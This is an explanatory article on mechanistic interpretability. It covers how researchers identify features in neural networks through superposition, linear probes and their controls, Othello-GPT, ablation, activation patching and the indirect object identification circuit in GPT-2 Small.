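# Identifying Features in Neural Networks by Their Causal and Functional Roles

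## What a feature is and what its role consists of

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers used in these calculations, called weights, and nobody writes down what any part of the finished network is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find this out by studying the network's internal parts. It usually describes networks in terms of features. A feature is, roughly, something inside the network that represents a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the language of a sentence.

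Researchers infer what an internal part of a neural network represents from its role, because they have no way to look it up. The role consists of three things: what determines the part's value, what the part changes and which step of the computation it performs. Researchers disagree about how far a role can settle what a feature is, partly because the word "feature" has several meanings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, lists the unclear nature of features among the field's most significant open questions.

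### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and outputs the results. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The activations of a part of the network are the values it takes for a given input. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

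Transformers, the design behind current language models, receive text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers. They then process these lists through two alternating kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, process each position separately. In this literature, a neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP layer, with a single activation at each position.

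*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as communicating through a residual stream, a list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its own result to. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token's numbers and everything that earlier layers have added. Room in the stream is scarce because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

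The stream's individual coordinates are arbitrary, because rotating the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. MLP neurons differ because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, so training can favour aligning features with neurons.

Adding a vector to the residual stream need not have a proportionate effect further on, even though each layer adds its output to the stream. John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why. Every later layer receives a different input and passes it through non-linear steps, so what those layers add changes too, in ways that can't be predicted from the architecture and can only be found by experiment.

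### Features as directions

A list of *n* activations is a point in a space of *n* dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the activations, and a neuron is a direction that runs along one axis. Several directions span a subspace, such as a plane.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) with spreading the phrase in machine learning. *Toy Models* gives the hypothesis a simple form. If features with directions *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on are present with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the activation is *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + … The strengths can depend on the input in complicated ways, and only the step from strengths to activations has to be linear. The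 best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". Representing features this way is also useful because a neuron in the next layer can pick one out with a single weighted sum.

"Linear" can refer to several claims, though, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes them: a linear classifier can separate the values of a concept, changing only the concept moves the activation along one fixed direction, or the vectors for simple concepts add up to the vector for a compound one. A successful classifier establishes only the first claim.

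*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately linear directions, from a strong version, in which all or the vast majority are. Sharkey and colleagues find good support for the weak version and cite work showing that the strong version is false for some models. They add that researchers have refuted an earlier assumption that every feature is one-dimensional, so a feature may need a subspace rather than a single line.

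### Superposition: three features in two neurons

A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

Suppose two hidden units, whose activations may be positive or negative, represent three features, A, B and C. A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87), so the three point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of the activations and that feature's direction, then apply a ReLU.

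| Features present | Activations of the two units | Raw readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a feature perfectly when it is present alone, but two features present together are each recovered at half strength, and all three cancel out. The scheme is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each of the three occurs independently on one input in twenty, two or more occur together on fewer than one input in a hundred.

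Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and reconstruct it, and varied the features' sparsity. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets, by dividing the squared length of its direction by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the directions, including its own. For the triangle this gives 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds, so the three features together use both dimensions.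 Real networks have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

The first unit in the table responds to A, B and C. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and they have found many such neurons. Superposition is one explanation. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives another: the network may have no more features than neurons, but the features' directions sit at an angle to the neurons' axes. With two features and two neurons, a 45-degree turn is enough to make both neurons polysemantic. The toy experiments show that superposition can occur, but they used features that the experimenters had defined and fed in, which nobody can do for a language model. Whether large networks rely on superposition is an open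 question, and recent studies of single neurons give reason to doubt it.

### What "feature" means

The word "feature" refers to at least three things: a property of the input, the internal unit that carries the property, and a basic variable of the algorithm that the network runs. Authors switch between these meanings, sometimes within a page. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out an example in a well-known 2020 paper on vision models. In that paper, features "are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network, but neurons also recognise "dog related features", which are in the picture.

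Philosophers of mind distinguish the content of a representation, which is the external condition it represents, from its vehicle, which is the internal thing that does the representing. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend this distinction to the field in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. It separates two questions that can be confused but need different experiments: whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy things, which is about content, and whether it does so with one neuron or with a direction across many, which is about the vehicle.

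Defining features by their content has proved hard. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but then an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would qualify as much as "cat" does. They also considered limiting features to properties humans can understand, but this would exclude anything a protein-folding model has discovered that chemists have not. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

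Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a subspace of the network's activations, possibly after a learned change of coordinates, and leave whether it means anything to be tested by experiment. They list four kinds of object that interpretability papers call features: neurons, directions, elements of a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a stricter working definition, which requires a geometric structure that predicts a concept and is also causally relevant to it. They warn that the structure a researcher finds may be one of many.

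The algorithmic sense is the most demanding. Sharkey and colleagues describe one view of networks, in which the weights implement an algorithm and different parts of the network learn different steps of it. A feature is then a variable that the algorithm uses, like a variable in a computer program. But no programmer wrote the trained network's algorithm, and the network may not run any single, clean algorithm.

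It is clearest to use "feature" for the vehicle, an internal unit that researchers think carries a property or does a job, and "property" for the content. Researchers then have to find out whether a feature in this sense is also a basic variable of the computation.

### Causal role and functional role

The causal role of an internal unit is the effect that changing it has on later activations and the output. Its functional role is broader. It is the job the unit does in the network's computation, including what determines its activation, which components use that activation, and which step the unit performs. Sharkey and colleagues say that a description of a component's functional role can give the causes of its activation or the subsequent effects, and preferably both.

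Knowing both what activates a unit and how it affects the output may not be enough to identify its role. Imagine a unit in a language model that is active on French text and that makes French words more likely in the output when researchers raise its activation. The unit could record the language of the text so far, for any later layer to use, or it could set the language of the reply. These languages are the same in most conversations. Researchers could distinguish the two roles by testing an English request for a French translation, where the languages differ, or by studying which later parts of the model read the unit and what they do with it. The unit's place in the computation is therefore separate evidence from its triggers and effects.

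Joshi and colleagues make similar distinctions about refusal, when a chatbot declines a request. If certain activations in a layer correlate with refusal, researchers may say that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they may say that intervening there has this effect under the conditions they tested. Neither result justifies claiming to have found *the* refusal mechanism. Some philosophers would require more than a causal and functional role before calling something a representation.

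### Blue eggs and red cubes

One role can also fit several descriptions, as an example from the researcher Lawrence Chan shows. A model looks at images of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes and has to name the kind of object. One layer represents the object's colour and shape, and the next layer uses these to choose the answer. Experimenters examine the model on twenty images. How many features does the layer that represents colour and shape have?

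The natural answer is two features, redness and cubeness, but one could equally count four, one for each kind of object. A single neuron in the next layer can detect any of these four. Suppose the layer's first number is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and its second is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. A neuron that halves the sum of the two numbers and applies a ReLU outputs 1 for a red cube and 0 for everything else, and similar sums yield the other three features. Geometrically, the four object features form two pairs of opposite directions, the same arrangement that the toy networks learned for four features in two dimensions. The same activations can therefore be described as two features without superposition or four features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues had noted in passing that whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers the features to be, and the number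 of features depends on it too.

There is even a description with twenty features, one for each image. It is accurate on all twenty and silent about the twenty-first.

An intervention may not show which description is better. If experimenters change the first number for a red egg from 1 to −1, the model answers "blue egg". Both descriptions predict this answer, though under the two-feature description the experimenters have changed the colour, and under the four-feature description they have switched one object off and another on. Evidence from elsewhere in the network could favour one of them. If another part of the network used only the first number, say to answer questions about colour, the two-feature description would cover both uses with the same variable, while the four-feature description would have to combine the red cube and the red egg again.

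Chan puts such descriptions on a spectrum, from memorised cases, through groups of similar cases, to the true primitives of the computation. He sees uses for all of them. Four groups are easier to test than every possible image. For facts that a model has memorised, such as the birthdays of celebrities, one feature for each fact may be exactly right. But an algorithm built on variables other than the network's own will probably generalise differently from the network.

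Researchers disagree about whether a network has one correct description. Sharkey and colleagues speak of carving a network at its joints, which suggests that it has a single correct decomposition. Williams and colleagues doubt this. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which level is the real one, and the best decomposition of a network may likewise depend on whether the aim is to control it or to understand how it generalises. Joshi and colleagues make the question precise using identifiability. A body of evidence narrows the possible explanations to a class whose members cannot be distinguished using that evidence, and other kinds of experiment may narrow the class further. On this view, the two-feature and four-feature descriptions compete only if an available experiment could distinguish them. Descriptions at several levels of detail are therefore acceptable,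 as long as none of them gets the result of an intervention wrong.

### How a method can create a feature

All of this assumes that the evidence reflects the network's own computation. But each of the main tools can produce artefacts, which are apparent features that come from the method or the data instead.

A probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a property from activations, may compute the property from information that the network never uses that way. An intervention may push activations to values that no ordinary input produces, causing behaviour that plays no part in the network's normal operation. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs activations from a few elements of a large learned dictionary, learns different elements when its training text changes. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually had no good element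 for refusal, while those trained on chat transcripts did. The choice of example inputs can also mislead. In one experiment they cite, people interpreted the same directions in the language model BERT very differently depending on which data set the examples came from.

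## Evidence from reading activations with probes

If a probe can predict a property from a network's activations on examples the probe wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that property. The network may not use that information, and much of the research on probes since 2019 has been about how to tell whether it does.

### Training and testing a linear probe

To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, researchers run it on sentences that linguists have already tagged, word by word, as nouns, verbs and so on. They record the list of activations *h* that one layer produces at each word, leave the model's weights alone, and train a separate classifier to predict the tags from *h*. A linear probe computes the probabilities of the tags as

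softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

where *A* is a grid of weights with one row for each tag and *b* is a list of constants. The score for "noun" is therefore a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the total, so that the results add up to 1. With two tags, scores of 2 for "noun" and 0 for "verb" give "noun" a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Training adjusts *A* and *b* until the correct tags get high probabilities, and researchers then measure accuracy on sentences that they kept out of training. Each row of *A* is a direction in activation space, so a successful linear probe also supplies a candidate for the feature's direction.

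High probe accuracy is only limited evidence that a network represents or uses a property. Activations preserve much of the original sentence, including information that later layers may not use. The probe may also learn to compute the property itself. For example, most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can identify each word can memorise its usual tag, whether or not the network represents grammar.

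### Controls for what the probe learns by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model with an embedding layer that represents each word in isolation and two further layers that use context. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

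| Probe on ELMo's first contextual layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units gained 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 points on the random ones. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first contextual layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe predict both real and random tags.

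Low selectivity doesn't show that a property is missing from the activations. Barez and colleagues treat it as inconclusive, because the probe's accuracy could have come from the activations or from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn random tags, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. It tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and the probe scored 74.48% on random tags even though other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. A random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the activations contain.

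Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

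Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of effort. Imagine that Alice has both the activations and the tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice has to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability *p*, sending that tag costs −log₂ *p* bits, so good predictions are cheap. But Bob needs the probe as well. In one version of the method, Alice pays for sending the probe's weights. In the other, she sends a small first batch of tags without a probe, both of them train the same probe on that batch, and she uses it to encode the next batch. They retrain after every batch. The total is

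*t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(next batch of tags | activations)

where *t*₁ is the size of the first batch, *K* is the number of possible tags and *p*ᵢ is the probe after *i* batches. A regularity that a probe can pick up from few examples gives a short code.

On ELMo's embedding layer, a large probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The code length, including the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, was shorter for the real tags, at 163,000 bits against 267,000 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs and found that accuracy was misleading for eight of them, while code length was misleading for none. They also replaced the weights above the embedding layer with random ones, and a probe on that network still identified 95.7% of parts of speech, against 97.8% for the trained network. The 97.8% alone is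 therefore not strong evidence of what the upper layers had learned.

Researchers often subtract a baseline for this reason, such as a probe's performance on the word embeddings alone. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that simple subtraction can mislead. Suppose a layer represents parts of speech only where the word leaves them open, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Such words are fairly rare, so the layer would score below the embeddings and appear to know less than nothing. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

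performance on [*B*; *h*] − performance on [*B*; 0]

Here *B* is the word's embedding, *h* is the layer's activations, and the second probe gets zeros in place of *h*. The difference measures the information the layer adds to the embedding. In RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer, simple subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the embeddings fades, and that information that depends on context persists much deeper into the network.

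### How complex a probe may be

These controls grew out of a dispute about how powerful a probe should be. Those who favour simple probes worry that a complex one will learn the task itself, as the 1,000-unit probe could. They also point out that the next layer's neurons could directly read whatever a linear probe can read.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating mutual information, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the tag *T* that comes from knowing the activations *R*:

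I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

H(*T*) is the uncertainty about *T* before seeing *R*, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. No probe can do better than the activations allow, so a probe's estimate of the information *R* carries about *T* is, if anything, too low, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task.

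The argument's proponents themselves pointed out an awkward consequence. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. Hewitt and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure, because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted document, for example, has as much mutual information with its topic as the readable version. A network's layers contribute by making properties easier to extract. Hewitt and colleagues therefore treat the choice of probe as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores a property, and measure how much information probes of that form can use.

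*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) showed that pursuing simplicity alone also fails. Very simple probes identified parts of speech more accurately from a code that assigns each word a number than from BERT, a widely studied transformer from 2018. A word's identity usually determines its part of speech, and the code gives that identity directly. The paper recommends using harder tasks and comparing curves of the best accuracy achievable at each level of probe complexity. When the task was to predict the full grammatical structure of a sentence, BERT did far better than representations that ignore context. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) similarly advises placing more trust in a difference between representations if it holds across a range of probe complexities, and distrusting accuracy where selectivity drops. The same trade-off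 between complexity and accuracy affects methods that match activations to the variables of an algorithm.

Simple probes seem better suited than complex ones to identifying features by their role, since the aim is to find information that the rest of the network can use. But later layers are non-linear, so they may still be able to use a property that no linear probe finds.

### Information that the network does not need

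Even an ideal probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making a property useless for the task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one set of networks, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with any decision. They trained a comparison set of networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

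Probes recovered tense about equally well from the networks that had seen only the past tense and from the others. In one design, the accuracies were 82.8% and 82.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from word embeddings that other researchers had trained beforehand. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings, the accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance. They also built an artificial task in which the network compared the first letters of two strings of *a*s and *b*s. They inserted a *c* at random into half the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller internal representations retained less of this information.

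In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) took the more direct approach of removing a property and observing how behaviour changed. They trained a linear probe for the property in BERT's final layer and projected the activations onto the space at right angles to the probe's directions. For example, if a probe uses only the first of two activations, the projection turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the procedure until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

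| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Word prediction was about 94% accurate before any removal. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions, which is good evidence that this part of BERT depends on that information or on something closely correlated with it. Information about where phrases start was easy to decode, but removing it did not lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses this information in earlier layers, which a test on the final layer would miss. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, the same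 removal lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 of them destroys nearly all the information. When the word was hidden, accuracy was 4.67% after removing either grammatical relations or random directions. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property would hurt performance. The method also removes only what linear probes can find, so a removal that does no harm may have left a non-linear version of the property in place.

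### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to connect a probe's result to the network's behaviour used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of squares, such as F5, D6, C3, without a board or the rules, and had to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without any of the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, had an error rate of 0.02%.

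Li and colleagues trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7%, but stayed at about 26% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board non-linearly.

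A sceptic could say that the probe, not the network, had worked out the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the probe might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello from its own training, and reconstruct the position. The probe's failure on the random network is some evidence against this, since that network also preserves information about the moves. But training the network could have put the moves into a form that is easier for the probe to use.

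Li and colleagues therefore chose a square, adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state, and repeated the adjustment in each later layer. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both missing and wrongly included moves. Altering the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network's predictions therefore depend on whatever the probe was reading.

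A linear probe can read the board state accurately if the squares are labelled relative to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with about 75% for linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty.

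The earlier linear probes failed because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let *m* be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when *m* × *t* is 1, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* can produce their product, though the non-linear probe could compute it. A linear probe for colour can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total, and guess the colour of the rest. It would then be right about 76% of the time, close to what the linear probes achieved.

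Nanda and colleagues then changed the model's representation of the board by adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the residual stream at each layer. Flipping a disc this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as much as the earlier method did. Erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

The interventions are consistent with both accounts. Whose turn it is stays fixed during an intervention, so changing a disc from white to black also changes it from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse. Other findings support the relative account. A single direction is enough to read or change whether a disc is "mine" or "yours", and some of the network's attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a probe can only find what researchers think to look for. The rules are the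 same for both colours, and only ownership matters for whether a move is legal, but black and white seemed the natural categories to people.

The network's representation of the board explains only part of what the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the complete board. Interventions on the board representation still worked at that stage of the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves, including shortcuts that work when few squares are empty.

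The finding does not seem to depend on one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that different models had learned similar features.

### Whether probes hold up on new data

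In Othello, researchers can generate as many examples as they need and know the correct answer for each one. Probes on large language models have to be trained on particular collections of text, where the intended property may correlate with topic, style or length. If a probe has learned to detect one of these instead, it should fail on text from another source.

Recent results on how well probes generalize are mixed. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes that estimate how likely a model is to answer a question correctly. They worked reasonably well on new data sets from the same domain, especially in mathematics, but did not transfer consistently between domains, such as from factual questions to mathematical ones. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes on models such as Qwen3, Llama and Mistral to predict the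 proficiency of language learners. These probes failed on collections of learners' writing other than those they were trained on. In Qwen3-4B, the linear probe seemed to capture nothing that transferred after about layer 25. The models may still represent proficiency, but the directions these probes found are poor candidates for that representation.

Successful transfer can be hard to interpret as well. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish likely from unlikely continuations of non-factual text, then tested them on true and false statements. Probes on "centroids", which describe how an MLP layer transforms its input, transferred better than probes on activations. The paper interprets this as confirmation that centroids capture the process of producing a truthful statement. But the probes had learned to recognise plausibility, and true statements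 are often more plausible than false ones. To separate truth from plausibility, researchers would need to test the probes on plausible false statements and implausible true ones.

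## Evidence from removing, swapping and adding activations

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe can read, researchers change activations and observe how the output changes. They can remove an activation (ablation), replace it with its value from another input (activation patching) or add a vector to it (steering). Each method measures a causal role directly. How much researchers can infer about the functional role depends on the value they put in, the rest of the run and how they score the output.

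### Ablation

Researchers ablate an attention head by overwriting its output and letting the later layers compute from the altered residual stream. They can replace the output with zero, with the head's average output over many inputs (mean ablation) or with its output on an unrelated input (resample ablation). If performance on a task falls, the task depended on that head.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary replacement value. If a head's output is always close to 5, later layers may rely on that constant, and replacing it with zero will disrupt them even if the head carries no information about the input. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average instead, which keeps the constant and removes only the variation around it.

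Ablation can't isolate one kind of information. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" is written in English, concerns a particular landmark and should be followed by a location. Ablating a component that handles any of this information could stop a model from outputting "Rome".

### Activation patching

Activation patching is more selective because it changes only what differs between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure:

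1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Louvre is in" (the corrupted prompt).
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value.
5. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome", then repeat for other layers and positions.

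A common measure is the logit difference. Logits are the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before the softmax turns them into probabilities, and here the difference is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Researchers often normalise the result:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch closed half the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

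The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Patching between the English sentence and its Italian translation would locate components that handle language, while patching between the Colosseum and the Louvre locates those that handle the landmark. Neither experiment would reveal a component that does the same thing on both of its prompts.

### Restoring one activation and corrupting one activation

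Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by putting an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. The two directions can give different results for the same component. Suppose a unit C determines the answer and depends on two earlier units, A and B, which are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

| Connection | Restoring only A in the corrupted run | Corrupting only A in the clean run |
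|---|---|---|
| AND gate: C needs both A and B | C stays off, because B is still off | C turns off |
| OR gate: C needs only one of them | C turns on | C stays on, because B is still on |

In this literature, an activation is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back, and necessary if corrupting it alone destroys the behaviour. If A and B are the inputs to a gate, A is necessary but not sufficient in an AND gate, and sufficient but not necessary in an OR gate. Both results depend on the state of B and on the pair of prompts. An experimenter who only restores activations, or only corrupts them, could conclude that A is irrelevant, although the network uses it in both gates.

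*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, makes this mistake when it takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. In the AND gate, restoring A does not change the output even though A carries relevant information.

Tests of sufficiency can also miss earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron is enough to recover the answer, because its clean value already includes the result of the earlier steps. Restoring the head alone has no effect. Corrupting each part in turn shows that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary.

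### The indirect object identification circuit

The standard historical example of this kind of work is Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Each test sentence named two people, such as Mary and John, and ended with a clause like "John gave a drink to". The correct next word was "Mary", the indirect object. The model preferred the correct name to the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

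Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, which changes a component's effect only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the output. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They first found three "name mover" heads that directly raised the logit of the correct name, then looked for the heads that influenced those, and repeated the process. In the resulting circuit, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others turn the name movers' attention away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Including supporting heads, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of these heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

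Wang and colleagues also tested these roles without patching. When they simulated a name mover attending entirely to one name, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. If their account is right, the model should also do worse when both names occur twice. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model wrongly prefer "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. This is better evidence of a functional role than the patching effects alone, because it tests what the circuit is supposed to compute on sentences that weren't used to find it.

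When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, it retained 87% of the logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the negative name movers and several other heads, did about as well, so this score is not enough to choose between the two circuits.

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had compensated for much of the loss. The simplest ablation test would therefore suggest that the heads that normally produce the answer hardly matter. Because of this, they proposed a stricter criterion called completeness, which requires the circuit and the whole model to behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The circuit met this criterion when they removed heads at random or by class. When they searched for the worst combinations, the gap between the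 circuit and the model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

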